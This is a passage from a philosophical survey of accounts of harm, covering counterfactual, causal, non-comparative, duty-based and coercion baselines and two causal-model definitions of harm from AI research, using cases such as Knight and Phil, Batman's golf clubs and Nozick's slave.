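Perhaps speakers select the baseline, rather than anything in the world they are describing. Norcross, in Eggleston's account of his view, holds that an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than the *appropriate alternative* would have done, and that the conversation helps to determine which alternative is appropriate. In his example, his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It is true to say that the will harmed him when people are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, and that it benefited him when they are discussing his behaviour as a son. Klocksiem reaches a similar position, but he does so because he thinks that counterfactual statements themselves shift with context.

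This has some plausibility, since people do disagree about such wills and may just have different comparisons in mind. But it doesn't fit Knight well. Immerman points out that anyone telling the story has to mention the dismemberment, so listeners have that alternative in mind and still think the choking harmed Phil. Norcross could reply that dismemberment isn't the appropriate alternative even then, but he would have to explain why not, and he declines to give a detailed theory. Carlson also argues that appealing to context doesn't rescue the CCA.

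Eggleston's criticism concerns how the word "harm" works. On Norcross's view, you could discuss an act on two consecutive days and truly say on the second, "Yesterday I called that act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act was not harmful." To Eggleston this sounds as wrong as saying that you spoke truly yesterday when you said the act took place in Colorado, but that it didn't take place there. Some words do shift like this. English speakers know that "here" picks out different places for different speakers, but nobody seems to know the same about "harm". Norcross is willing to accept that ordinary speakers are mistaken, since people have been wrong about gods and phlogiston. Eggleston answers that those were mistakes about what exists, and that it is much less likely that everybody misunderstands how one of their own common words works.

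Johansson and Risberg also test whether "harmful" depends on context in the way "tall" does. A man of 190 centimetres is tall among his colleagues but not among basketball players. Yet one can truly call a mosquito bite harmful even in a conversation about deaths and other catastrophes.

Eggleston's own proposal is close to Immerman's. He would compare an act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent, and he doesn't choose between the two. In Norcross's case of the buttons, the agent could have spared the victim entirely but presses a button that leaves him in agony only slightly milder than if she had pressed none. Norcross thinks she obviously doesn't benefit the victim. Eggleston's proposal implies that she does, and he accepts this, though he says only a monster would have chosen that button. To support his view, he reverses the case. Vincent is about to enjoy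 extreme pleasure, each button would reduce it, and Angela presses the one that reduces it least. We wouldn't say that she benefited Vincent merely because all the other buttons were worse, since she took away a little of his pleasure.

The reversed case is persuasive, but it also shows how heavily these baselines depend on what is already happening before the agent arrives. In this case, the agony began through no fault of hers. If she had set up the machine herself, the same reasoning would count pressing the button as a benefit. The case of the kick and the song also counts against Eggleston's baselines as well as Immerman's, because an inactive agent neither kicks nor sings.

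A contrastivist avoids choosing a baseline by treating harm as a relation between two acts. The choking harms Phil compared with leaving him alone and benefits him compared with dismembering him. Immerman objects that by this standard nearly everything is both a harm and a benefit. A hundred-dollar gift harms the recipient compared with two hundred, and a gruesome murder benefits the victim compared with a more gruesome one. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* looks for a firmer way to select alternatives, based on the practical questions that a situation raises rather than on how people talk about it.

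### Freak events and missing facts

All these proposals presuppose facts about what would have happened. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if the laws of physics are chancy, there are hardly ever enough such facts. On several interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws give only probabilities for where particles will be, so a ball you let go of has a tiny chance of staying in the air. A world where it does matches ours up to the moment of release and breaks no law, so by the standard test it is among the closest. "It would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in *all* the closest worlds, so it isn't true.

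The consequences for harm are severe. Suppose a woman dies at 20. In three of the closest worlds in which she survives, her life is better than her actual one by 2, 4 and 6 units. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages her brain's pain centre, and decades of agony make her life 10 units worse. Her death is then somewhere between a harm of 6 and a benefit of 10, and there is no fact about where in that range it falls. Almost any event would be indeterminate in this way. Some physicists favour deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, but Pitcovski and Peet don't think this helps much, because a world like ours could have chancy laws, and a genocide there would surely harm its victims.

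Pitcovski and Peet argue that the natural response, ignoring the freak worlds, fails when the freak event actually happened. They object to three versions of it: looking at what happens in most of the closest worlds, treating very untypical events as making a world more distant, and holding that one world is closest as a matter of brute fact. Suppose a woman's life is heading for a score of −100 and some process is about to raise it to 150. An event stops that process but also makes possible a bizarre quantum accident, which raises her score to 200.

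She is at 200 with the event and would have been at 150 without it, so it benefited her by 50. If the event had not happened, the closest worlds in which it does happen would be ordinary ones with no lucky accident, where she is at −100. By the same formula, the absence of the event would then have benefited her by 250. The absence therefore counts as five times as beneficial as the event, even though it would have left her with less. We must give up either the formula or the principle that if someone would have been no better off without a beneficial event, the event benefits her more than its absence would have.

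Pitcovski and Peet suspect that the CCA is at fault, but they see no other account that explains the harm of being deprived of something, as in death. The puzzle doesn't favour Immerman or Hanna over the CCA, since freak worlds also arise for "if Knight had done nothing to Phil". Free choice may cause a similar difficulty even without quantum mechanics. Hanna has some sympathy for the view that there is no fact about what a person would freely have done, and suggests that we could then speak of acts that are *probably* harmful. That seems sensible for everyday purposes, though it makes the agent's character matter again, because a violent man's probable alternatives are worse.

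### What the act causes

Causal accounts avoid some of these difficulties by looking at what the act brought about. On these accounts, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a historical version, on which the event must cause her to be worse off than she was before. Phil was well before the choking injured him, so it harmed him regardless of what Knight would otherwise have done. Vince's accomplice is also irrelevant, because Vince's blow broke the hand. On this account, neither a bad temper nor a backup gives the agent an advantage, whereas on the worse than nothing account a backup still does.

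Zhou leaves the theory of causation open but assumes that simple counterfactual theories are false. Zhou needs this assumption because, if "the blow caused the injury" meant only that there would have been no injury without the blow, the accomplice's presence would again clear Vince.

In the usual objection, a doctor gives a dying woman a drug that slows her decline, and she is worse off afterwards than before. But the definition requires the doctor to cause the decline, and the disease caused it. Johansson and Risberg have a more difficult case. A boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother, who wants him to stay ill, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. She has obviously harmed him, although he is exactly as well as he was before the drug.

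Thomson has suggested replying, on behalf of the historical view, that the boy already had good prospects of recovery and is worse off for losing them. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) points out that a similar patient is still worse off than before he fell ill, and that the drug makes this last longer. But this compares the patient with how he was before the illness rather than just before the drug, so we have to decide how far back to go. Unruh also describes a patient born with a painful condition, who has no better past to use as a comparison.

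Rescues are also difficult cases. The pedestrian whose rescuer dislocated her shoulder is worse off than she was before she met him. Zhou's definition concerns pro tanto harm, so it can count the shoulder as a harm without condemning the rescue. A measure of overall harm would have to include the death he prevented, but preventing a death doesn't make someone better off than she *was*. To count it as a benefit, we still seem to need the comparison with what would have happened without the rescue.

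This makes the verdict on Mara's case depend, oddly, on whether the poison had already made her ill. If it had, the antidote improved her condition, and the sale benefited her. If she still felt well, the antidote only prevented a decline, and the main change the sale caused was the loss of her savings, so it harmed her. But a passing chemist who had nothing to do with the poisoning and charged her the same price would have harmed her just as much, even though the verdict of harm may seem right in the original case.

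Another causal version compares the state that an act causes with how the person would have fared if she had not been in that state. Johansson and Risberg test it with a case in which a hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease. Each of the first ninety-nine has a pill that would leave Batman moderately well off. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly better off. The first fan cures him. In the closest possible world where Batman isn't at that moderately high level, he got the strawberry pill and is better off, so this version implies that the first fan harmed him. It likewise implies that giving someone kind words in place of a nicer meal is harmful.

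### Bad states, with or without a comparison

Non-comparative accounts of harm don't use a baseline. Shiffrin's *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012) begins with an asymmetry: preventing and relieving harms seems to matter more than providing benefits, even larger ones. This would be hard to explain if harm were just being made worse off and benefit just being made better off. Rabenberg reports that her test for harm is a severe clash with the person's will, which a partly crushed windpipe presumably meets. The test requires no comparison, so it doesn't matter whether Phil would have ended up at 100 or at 10, and the friend who receives kind words isn't in a bad condition merely because a meal would have pleased her more.

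Death is the obvious problem for the view that harming means causing a state that is bad in itself. As Johansson and Risberg point out, killing someone painlessly typically does her no harm on this view, because being dead isn't such a state. Shiffrin's version may do somewhat better, since most people very much want to go on living. But it is hard to see whose will being dead conflicts with once the person no longer exists.

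Losses that leave someone well off are also a problem for non-comparative accounts. Unruh's example is a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. She is still very clever and isn't badly off, but she seems to have been harmed. A non-comparativist can say, as Shiffrin says about the billionaire and his thousand dollars, that she has only lost a benefit. Unruh replies that losses generally support claims to compensation, while failures to receive a benefit generally don't. If losing something isn't a harm, those claims need some other basis.

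Unruh therefore combines two tests. On her *hybrid* account, a person suffers a harm if and only if either her life contains ill-being, which covers the patient born in pain, or her well-being is lower than it was before, which covers the professor. Unruh argues that the two tests belong to one theory because in both cases something adversely affects the person's actual welfare, whereas missing a benefit changes only how her life compares with one she never had. The tests can give different results for the same person. Suppose a fairy's potion reduces Cinderella's terrible toothache to a mild one. She is still in a harmed state, because the tooth hurts, but she is also in a benefited state, because it hurts less. Unruh warns against adding the harm and the benefit together, because they have different baselines.

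She suggests, as a first approximation, measuring the size of a loss by multiplying its depth by its length. Someone who drops from 100 to 50 for ten years suffers a harm of 500. Like the CCA, this method produces a number, but the number doesn't depend on any alternative the agent had in mind.

However, the account covers only *suffering* harm. Phil is in a harmed state, and so is a man whose nose somebody would have broken in any case. Whether Knight *harmed* Phil is a separate question about how Knight's act relates to that state. Unruh thinks this distinction explains the CCA's appeal, because the CCA captures our intuitions about harming and about responsibility for someone's condition. But then Knight can concede that Phil is in a harmed state and still deny having harmed him, on the ground that Phil would otherwise have been in a worse state. Only the theory of harming can rule out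 this defence. In a doctoral thesis, Unruh develops a two-dimensional theory of harming and argues that it needs a causal dimension. That seems right, given how well causation handles the case of Vince and his accomplice.

### Negative influence

Johansson and Risberg think that philosophers have looked for a more elaborate account of harm than they need. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, they propose that an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects her well-being, and they offer no further analysis. The Joker's tear gas adversely affects Batman even though the Joker would otherwise have sprayed both of Batman's eyes. By the same reasoning, Knight's choking adversely affects Phil, and the mother's drug adversely affects her son. Kind words affect a sad friend's well-being for the better, while killing someone normally affects her lifetime well-being for the worse.

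The proposal also excludes mere signs of harm. Suppose that a being who is omniscient by nature believes that Robin is in pain, and would have lacked that belief only if Robin had not been in pain. Robin would have been better off if the being had not formed the belief, so the CCA implies that the belief harms him, even though it has no influence on his well-being.

Johansson and Risberg respond to the obvious objection that "adversely affects her well-being" just means "harms her". They reply that an analysis of a word's meaning can hardly be faulted for having the same meaning as the word, and that the two notions differ anyway, since a bad revision can adversely affect a poem but nobody can harm a poem. They also think the proposal is not trivial, because it implies that both the CCA and the usual causal accounts are false. They concede that it is less informative than those accounts,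 but they regard some of its vagueness as a merit, because when it is unclear whether an act harmed someone, it will usually be just as unclear whether the act affected her adversely.

This proposal is probably the most reliable guide to verdicts, partly because it implies so little. But if the strength of Phil's claim depends on how much worse Knight made things for him, we need to know whether the amount is 40 or some other figure, and we can't work that out from "adversely affects".

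### Four cases compared

Zhou, in a later survey, still finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm. The table applies the main accounts to four cases. The sale is the poisoner's sale of the antidote to Mara, considered on its own unless otherwise noted. The death is painless and cuts short a good life. Some verdicts extend the accounts to cases that their defenders don't discuss.

| Account | Knight's choking | Sale of the antidote | Kind words | Death |
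|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | benefit | benefit | harm | harm |
| Worse than nothing | harm | benefit; harm if we include the poisoning | benefit | harm |
| Fundamental intentions | harm | benefit; perhaps harm if he poisoned her in order to sell | benefit | harm |
| States of affairs | choking a benefit, attack a harm | benefit | words a harm, cheering-up a benefit | harm |
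| Contextualist | varies with the conversation | varies | varies | varies, but usually harm |
| Historical | harm | benefit if she was already ill; otherwise harm | benefit | harm only if the dead can be worse off than before |
| Non-comparative | harm | harm only if losing her savings leaves her in a bad state | no harm | doubtful |
| Hybrid | Phil suffers a harm | Mara suffers a harm, but the seller's part is open | no harm once she is cheerful | unclear, as for the historical account |
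| Negative influence | harm | probably a benefit on balance | benefit | harm |

Several accounts give the expected answer about Knight, kind words and death, but the sale is harder. When they count it as a harm, they do so because we have included the poisoning or because the price was high, and the price would hurt Mara just as much if she paid it to the innocent chemist. On most views, the chemist is free to keep or sell his antidote, whereas the poisoner seems obliged to give her his. The baselines in the table can't capture that difference because it lies in what the two men owe her.

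## Baselines set by what the agent owed

If the poisoner owes Mara the antidote and the chemist does not, a baseline that refers to duties can distinguish their sales. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes his remark that one can harm another "by denying him what is due to him". The person may be no worse off than before, but he is worse off "than he should then be".

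This suggests comparing the victim's actual condition with how she would have fared if the agent had acted permissibly. That is the *duty-based baseline*. Many writers call it a moralized baseline, because we have to answer a moral question before we can use it. If *d* is what would have happened had the agent acted permissibly, then:

harm of *a* = W(*d*) − W(*a*)

Knight was not permitted to choke Phil or to dismember him. If Knight had acted permissibly, he would have left Phil alone, at 100, so the choking harms Phil by 40. Knight's temper doesn't change this, because *d* excludes any wrong he was about to do. Backups don't matter either. If Vince had acted permissibly, he would have called off his accomplice, so the blow to Lena's hand harms her by 30. Owen would have delivered Ruth's medicine if he had acted permissibly, so selling it harms her by 60, even though he would have gone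 fishing if he hadn't sold it.

Suppose Mara would have scored 95 if she had received the antidote free of charge and kept her savings. If the poisoner owed it to her free of charge, the poisoner harms her by 20 by selling it to her. Assuming the chemist was free to keep his antidote, he benefits her by 55 when he sells it at the same price.

The duty-based baseline also works for goods that someone pays for but never receives. In an example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), Bob has paid in advance for a set of golf clubs, and the clerk does not give them to him. Bob had no clubs before and has none now, so a comparison with his earlier condition shows no loss. The CCA implies that the clerk harmed him only if she would otherwise have handed them over, whereas the duty-based baseline implies that she harmed him in either case.

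Raz's wording is a little too broad for this purpose. If Phil's employer has cheated him of his wages, Phil is already worse off than he should be when Knight arrives, but Knight is not responsible for that. To assess what Knight did, we should imagine that Knight had acted as he should have, but that the employer had still cheated Phil.

### When several acts were permissible

The definition is incomplete, because an agent can often act permissibly in several ways. Suppose Bob's voucher entitles him to one of three sets of clubs, and the shop may choose which. He would score 60 with the plain set, 70 with the standard set and 90 with the best one. The clerk usually hands over the standard set, but today she gives him nothing, which leaves him at 50. She has harmed him by 10, 20 or 40, depending on whether the baseline is the permissible act that is worst for him, the one that is most likely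 or the one that is best for him.

| What the clerk gives Bob | His score | Least generous baseline (60) | Likeliest baseline (70) | Best baseline (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | harm of 10 | harm of 20 | harm of 40 |
| Plain set | 60 | 0 | harm of 10 | harm of 30 |
| Standard set | 70 | benefit of 10 | 0 | harm of 20 |
| Best set | 90 | benefit of 30 | benefit of 20 | 0 |

The best baseline is hard to accept because it implies that a clerk who hands over the standard set harms Bob by 20, even though she has given him everything he paid for. It also implies that no permissible act could ever benefit anyone. All three baselines coincide for a trustee, who has to do the best she can for a beneficiary, because her best act is the only permissible one. Her case therefore gives no reason to prefer the best baseline to the other two.

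If the baseline is the likeliest permissible act, the amount of harm again depends on the agent's character. If a generous clerk and a stingy one both steal Bob's clubs, the generous one harms him more, because she would probably have given him a better set. One could instead define the likeliest permissible act as the one closest to what the agent actually did. But then every permissible act is its own baseline and neither harms nor benefits anyone, so pulling someone out of a river would not benefit them.

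The least generous baseline fits what Bob can insist on, the plain set. It goes wrong when the agent could permissibly have done something else that was bad for the victim. Suppose Knight could have applied for the job Phil wanted and would have got it, leaving Phil at 55. Knight had no interest in the job, but taking it was permissible. The least generous permissible act then leaves Phil at 55, so by this baseline the choking, which leaves him at 60, benefits him by 5. Courts face a version of this problem when a defendant argues that he could lawfully have caused the same loss.

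The best repair is probably to set the baseline by the particular duty the agent breached. The clerk had to hand over one of three sets, and the plain one would have been enough. Knight had to keep his hands off Phil. If he had done so, he still would not have applied for the job, so Phil would have been at 100. We should also exclude any other wrong that Knight would have done Phil instead, since otherwise he could lower the baseline by being ready to slander him. But we have no reason to add a permissible harm that he was never going to cause.

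### The clubs that Batman kept

The main argument for bringing duty into the definition concerns people who withhold a benefit. In the full version of Bradley's case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Batman had not changed his mind, he would have given Robin the clubs, and Robin would have been happier. The CCA therefore implies that Batman's decision harms Robin. Bradley found this implausible, because Batman had merely failed to benefit Robin. This is the *omission problem*, or failure to benefit problem.

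If the clerk and Batman were each about to hand over the clubs when a friend talked them out of it, and the clubs would have raised Bob's and Robin's well-being by the same amount, the two cases have the same causal structure and the same losses. Yet it is natural to say that the clerk harmed Bob and that Batman did not harm Robin. The duty-based baseline explains the difference, because the clerk had Bob's money and owed him the clubs, while Batman was free to keep his own. Immerman's worse than nothing account implies that Batman did not harm Robin, but it also implies that the clerk did not harm Bob, because Bob gets no clubs if she does nothing.

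Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin, though only a little. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, and that the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind. If the change of mind didn't harm Robin, neither did the Joker. Like Bradley, Hanna suspects that moral judgement distorts our verdicts here. Anyone who still objects could say that small losses don't count as harms, but if the gift were large enough, Batman would still harm Robin on this view, and Hanna thinks that is the right result. The premise that the Joker harms Robin is open to doubt, however, because he only gave Batman bad advice about Batman's own property. Someone who thinks that Batman didn't harm Robin can say the same of the Joker.

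In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Klocksiem gives a different reply, which distinguishes the existence of a harm from responsibility for it. On his view, Robin suffers a harm, as the CCA implies, but it doesn't follow that Batman *does* harm. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) sets out his conditions. An agent does harm only if he is causally or morally responsible for it. He is causally responsible if he starts the chain of causes that produces the harm, or contributes enough to it. He is morally responsible if he causes the harm in a way that breaches an obligation, or if he fails in an obligation to prevent or reduce it. Batman kept what he had and had no obligation to give it away. The clerk did have an obligation, so by these conditions she harms Bob.

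This compromise is attractive because duty helps determine who does harm without being part of the definition of harm. Carlson and colleagues raise several objections. Klocksiem's view still implies that Batman's *decision* harms Robin, which critics of the CCA find implausible. It is also odd to say that Batman does something that is a harm to Robin without harming him. Someone who performs a kick thereby kicks, and "harm" seems to work the same way.

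Their most damaging case adds a second set of clubs. Batman owns a superb set and a slightly inferior one. He gives Robin the inferior set, but would otherwise have given him the superb one. This time he actively brings about Robin's situation, so Klocksiem's conditions imply that he harms Robin, but that he would have done no harm by keeping both sets. This can't be right, because the gift leaves Robin much better off than getting nothing would have.

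Carlson and colleagues also ask which harm Robin suffers when Batman keeps the clubs. Klocksiem holds that some events are harmful only because they lead to other events, as stubbing a toe is harmful because of the pain it causes. He counts Batman's decision as one of these, but it causes Robin no pain. The only plausible candidate for the harm it leads to is a negative event, such as Robin's *not* being as happy as he would have been. If there are such events, people suffer a harm every time they miss a benefit, and nearly every time they get one, since a man who receives $50 has at the same moment not received $1,000.

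The duty-based baseline gives the right result in the case of the two sets of clubs, provided that we use the least generous permissible act. Batman could permissibly have kept both sets, so giving Robin the inferior one benefits him. If the baseline were the best permissible act, giving Robin that set would harm him, and almost every present would harm its recipient.

None of this proves that duty belongs in the definition of harm. One could also say that Bob and Robin suffer the same loss, but only Bob has a complaint because only he had a claim to the clubs. For many purposes it hardly matters which description we use, but it does if we want to use harm to explain why people have the claims they do.

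### The circularity objection

Suppose Phil asks why Knight acted wrongly, and someone answers that Knight harmed him. On the duty-based definition, this means that Phil is worse off than he would have been if Knight had acted permissibly. That is true, but it presupposes that Knight acted wrongly, so it can't explain why his act was wrong.

Tahzib examines this problem in political philosophy. Many liberals accept John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, under which the state may interfere with people's choices only to prevent harm to others. They use it to explain particular rights. For example, they argue that people have a right to freedom of conscience because their beliefs harm nobody else. Raz's definition reverses this explanation, because we can call people's beliefs harmless only after we have decided on other grounds that they may believe what they like.

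Raz used this feature to argue that a government can encourage good lives without violating the harm principle. He thought that a government has a duty to provide its citizens with valuable ways of life to choose from, and that it harms them if it fails in this duty. Tahzib points out that the same argument works with almost any duty. A theocrat could say that the state has a duty to save souls, and that it harms its citizens if it does not run an inquisition. Tahzib thinks that we can exclude such cases, perhaps by requiring the underlying moral theory to be minimally plausible. But he accepts that on this view the harm principle explains almost nothing and is shorthand for a theory of justice. He suspects that we would do better to drop the word "harm" and argue about the theories directly, which is close to Bradley's conclusion.

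A defender of the duty-based baseline doesn't have to go that far. Ruth has a claim to her medicine because it is hers and because Owen took on the job of delivering it, and we can know this without knowing how much harm she would suffer if he failed. Measured against the baseline, his failure left her 60 worse off, and that figure can help determine how strong her claim was and what he should pay. This is not circular, because the size of the harm explains how serious her complaint is without having to explain why she has one.

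Knight's duty is more difficult, since it is natural to think that he must not choke Phil because choking injures people. John Harris made a similar point about a drunk who falls face down in a puddle while a bystander does nothing. Eric D'Arcy had argued that the death is a consequence of the bystander's inaction only if people ordinarily help in such cases or ought to help. In a passage quoted in *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981), Harris replied that this is backwards, and that the bystander has a duty to save the drunk because the drunk will otherwise die.

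To meet this point we need a notion of a bad effect that doesn't depend on duty, and pro tanto harm can provide one, at least on a list like Bradley's. Choking causes pain and damages the voice, whatever else the agent might have done, and these effects explain why Knight may not do it. His duty then sets the baseline for measuring how much worse off he left Phil. This removes the circularity, but only by giving "harm" two meanings. The duty-based baseline now measures how much of a person's misfortune a particular agent has to answer for, and no longer defines harm in general.

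That is a reasonable concession, since the baseline never suited earthquakes, which have no duties to breach. Hanna adds the case of justified killing in self-defence, which harms the attacker although the defender does nothing wrong.

Thomson's case of a kick in the shin that saves four lives shows a remaining circularity. Suppose the kick leaves the victim 5 units worse off. Because the kick is permissible, it leaves him exactly where a permissible act would, so the harm is zero. But if the strength of the victim's claim depends on the amount of harm, as on the Aggravation Principle, his claim has no strength, and a much smaller good than saving four lives should have been enough to justify the kick.

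We can avoid this circularity by asking how the victim would have fared if the agent had respected his claim, whether or not the agent had to. The victim would then have kept his 5 units. His claim has some strength, and he may be due compensation even though the kick was right. So if the baseline is to measure the strength of claims, we should define it by those claims rather than by what was permissible overall.

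### Threats, offers and Nozick's slave

Philosophers have argued over baselines for coercion since 1969, when Robert Nozick published an influential essay on the subject. On the usual view, people coerce others by threats and not by offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. The wording alone doesn't show which is which, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". To tell a threat from an offer, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. If you keep your money, the robber will hurt you, which is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their money. If you don't pay the company, you go without its drug, as you would have done anyway.

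Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and then gave a case in which "expected" has two meanings. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a disagreeable task. Suppose that a day with a beating scores 20 for the slave, a day without one scores 60, and doing the task lowers his score by 10. If the slave refuses, he will be beaten and score 20.

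Kiener, in *Coercion*, explains Nozick's two baselines. The statistical baseline is what we would normally expect to happen, which is another beating and leaves the slave at 20. By that standard he loses nothing by refusing, and the owner is offering to raise him to 50. The moral baseline is what morality requires, which is at least that the owner not beat him, and this puts him at 60. By that standard the owner is threatening to leave him 40 below where he should be. The case resembles Knight's because the owner's own cruelty lowers the statistical baseline. It also shows that the moral baseline can be unclear, since the owner should not own a slave at all and the slave should therefore be much higher than 60.

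Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so he faces a threat. In a related case, a dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now demands that the addict also do something unpleasant. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer not to supply drugs at all. But the addict prefers the old arrangement, so he too faces a threat.

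Nozick's rule doesn't carry over to harm. Robin could expect to receive the golf clubs, although Batman had no duty to give them to him, and Robin would prefer the baseline on which he gets them. The rule would therefore imply that Batman harms him, which brings back the omission problem. In the case of coercion, Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ. But if preferences always set the baseline, an electricity company that cut off customers for not paying their bills would be threatening them, since most people would like free electricity.

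Zimmerman objects to moral baselines altogether. He thinks coercion is wrong because it makes people less free. If a proposal is coercive only because someone has violated a prior right, then the violation, rather than the loss of freedom, explains the wrong. He is mainly interested in whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. Socialists and their opponents have treated this as a question about freedom. If coercion depended on prior rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and Zimmerman says nobody would then care whether it was also coercive.

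His alternative, as Kiener reports it, is that even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a better situation. For example, an employer might offer someone a badly paid job while preventing her from looking for work elsewhere. This account fits the slave owner, who is the reason the slave has no better option. It also distinguishes the poisoner from the chemist without appealing to duty, because only the poisoner put Mara in need of an antidote.

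But it doesn't explain every case. White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* imagines someone who refuses to investigate the theft of your jewels unless you pay him $1,000. A private investigator may do this, but a police detective may not. Neither stole the jewels or is otherwise keeping you from a better situation. The difference is that the detective already has a duty to investigate, just as the clerk already has a duty to hand over the clubs.

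White uses another pair of cases to show that the size of the threatened loss doesn't determine whether a threat is permissible. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't finish his reports, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job. White doesn't conclude that threats are wrong only when the threatened act is wrong. Blackmailers often threaten to reveal something they would be free to reveal, and making the threat is still wrong.

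Both sides in this debate have good examples. According to Kiener, those who reject moral baselines point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even if he is justified. But they often admit that they can't directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid, and that this may require judging whether the pressure was legitimate. One solution is to use different baselines for different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* attribute a view of this kind to Alan Wertheimer, best known for defending a moral baseline. The same approach seems right for harm. Phil's doctor needs to know what the choking did to his throat, regardless of what Knight owed him, but what Knight owed him does matter to Phil's claim against Knight.

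### Two definitions from AI research

In 2022, two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of harm, partly because automated systems were starting to make decisions in medicine and on the roads. Both groups used causal models, sets of equations that describe how some variables depend on others. Such a model lets one calculate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

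Richens and colleagues start from the CCA but compare the agent's act with a *default action*, which the user of the definition has to specify. In simplified form:

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is the person's utility, a number representing how good an outcome is for her. The expected value is an average over the ways things might have gone under the default action, weighted by their probability given what actually happened. A similar formula, with the subtraction reversed, gives the benefit.

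Their main example shows why someone might want to count harms separately. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. But if the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, while half of the patients the second kills would have recovered without it. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the second treatment's expected harm is 0.1 per patient.

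The result depends on the default, which Richens and colleagues often base on the agent's duty. If a doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, the default is giving it, so he has harmed the patient. If a bystander with no duty of care does nothing, the default is also doing nothing, so he has harmed nobody. Likewise, the clerk's default is to hand over the clubs, while the default for someone who merely considered giving them away is to keep them. But Richens and colleagues don't always follow duty. When a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, they use no treatment as the default, to find out what the drug did. They give no general method for choosing a default, and they regard the freedom to choose as an advantage.

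The user may also have to decide which effects of an act to include. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve can steal his $2, and Eve then gives up. Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve and conclude that Alice harmed Bob by $1. In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. This time they include the effect on Eve and conclude that Alice did Bob no harm overall. The two cases have the same causal model, so the reason for treating them differently must come from outside that model. In this example, it comes from Alice's purpose in shooting Bob, which was to prevent the torture.

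Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome has a lower utility for her than the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The account uses a technical definition of causation that allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the act changes. This lets it handle cases of preemption. If Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still causes his death, and it harms him if the default is that he is alive.

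When a doctor prescribes the right drug and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction, Beckers and colleagues think a default utility works better than a default action. The natural default action is the one the doctor took, which would make the harm zero. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by choosing no treatment as the default, as they do in their own example. So both definitions can give the right answer, but in each case someone has to know that answer before choosing the default.

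The same is true of the golf clubs. If Robin's default utility is what he has without them, Batman does him no harm by keeping them. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set at the start of every season, Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that the default includes the clubs and that Batman harms him. They make a similar point about waiters, who are harmed when a customer leaves no tip in the United States, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. These defaults come from custom as much as from duty. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting them, and they see it as an advantage of their definition that people who disagree about euthanasia, for example, can express this as a disagreement about the default. Bob's voucher raises the same question of where to set the default. If we rescale his scores to run from 0 to 1, his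 default could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9, and a clerk who gives him the standard set harms him only if it is 0.9.

Whether an act counts as strict harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, also called Bob. His utility is 0.5, but it would have been 0 if the cars had collided and 1 if he had escaped injury. The manufacturer designed the system to choose only between hitting the fence and doing nothing. With those two alternatives and a default of 1, the car harms Bob but does not *strictly* harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have been worse for him. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, and we add this third alternative, the car strictly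 harms him. By the same reasoning, Knight does Phil no strict harm if the only alternatives are choking and dismemberment, so leaving Phil alone has to be included as well.

Beckers and colleagues extended their definition to amounts and probabilities of harm in a companion paper, but a more precise measure still needs a default. Neither definition mathematically excludes the agent's own bad habits as that default. Richens and colleagues allow the default to be a policy, and the slave owner's policy is to beat his slave every morning. With that policy as the default action, or with 20 out of 100 as the default utility, tomorrow's beating does the slave no harm. To exclude these defaults, we need a moral reason why an agent's own wrongdoing should not weaken other people's claims against him.

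## Why an agent's wrongdoing should not weaken claims against him

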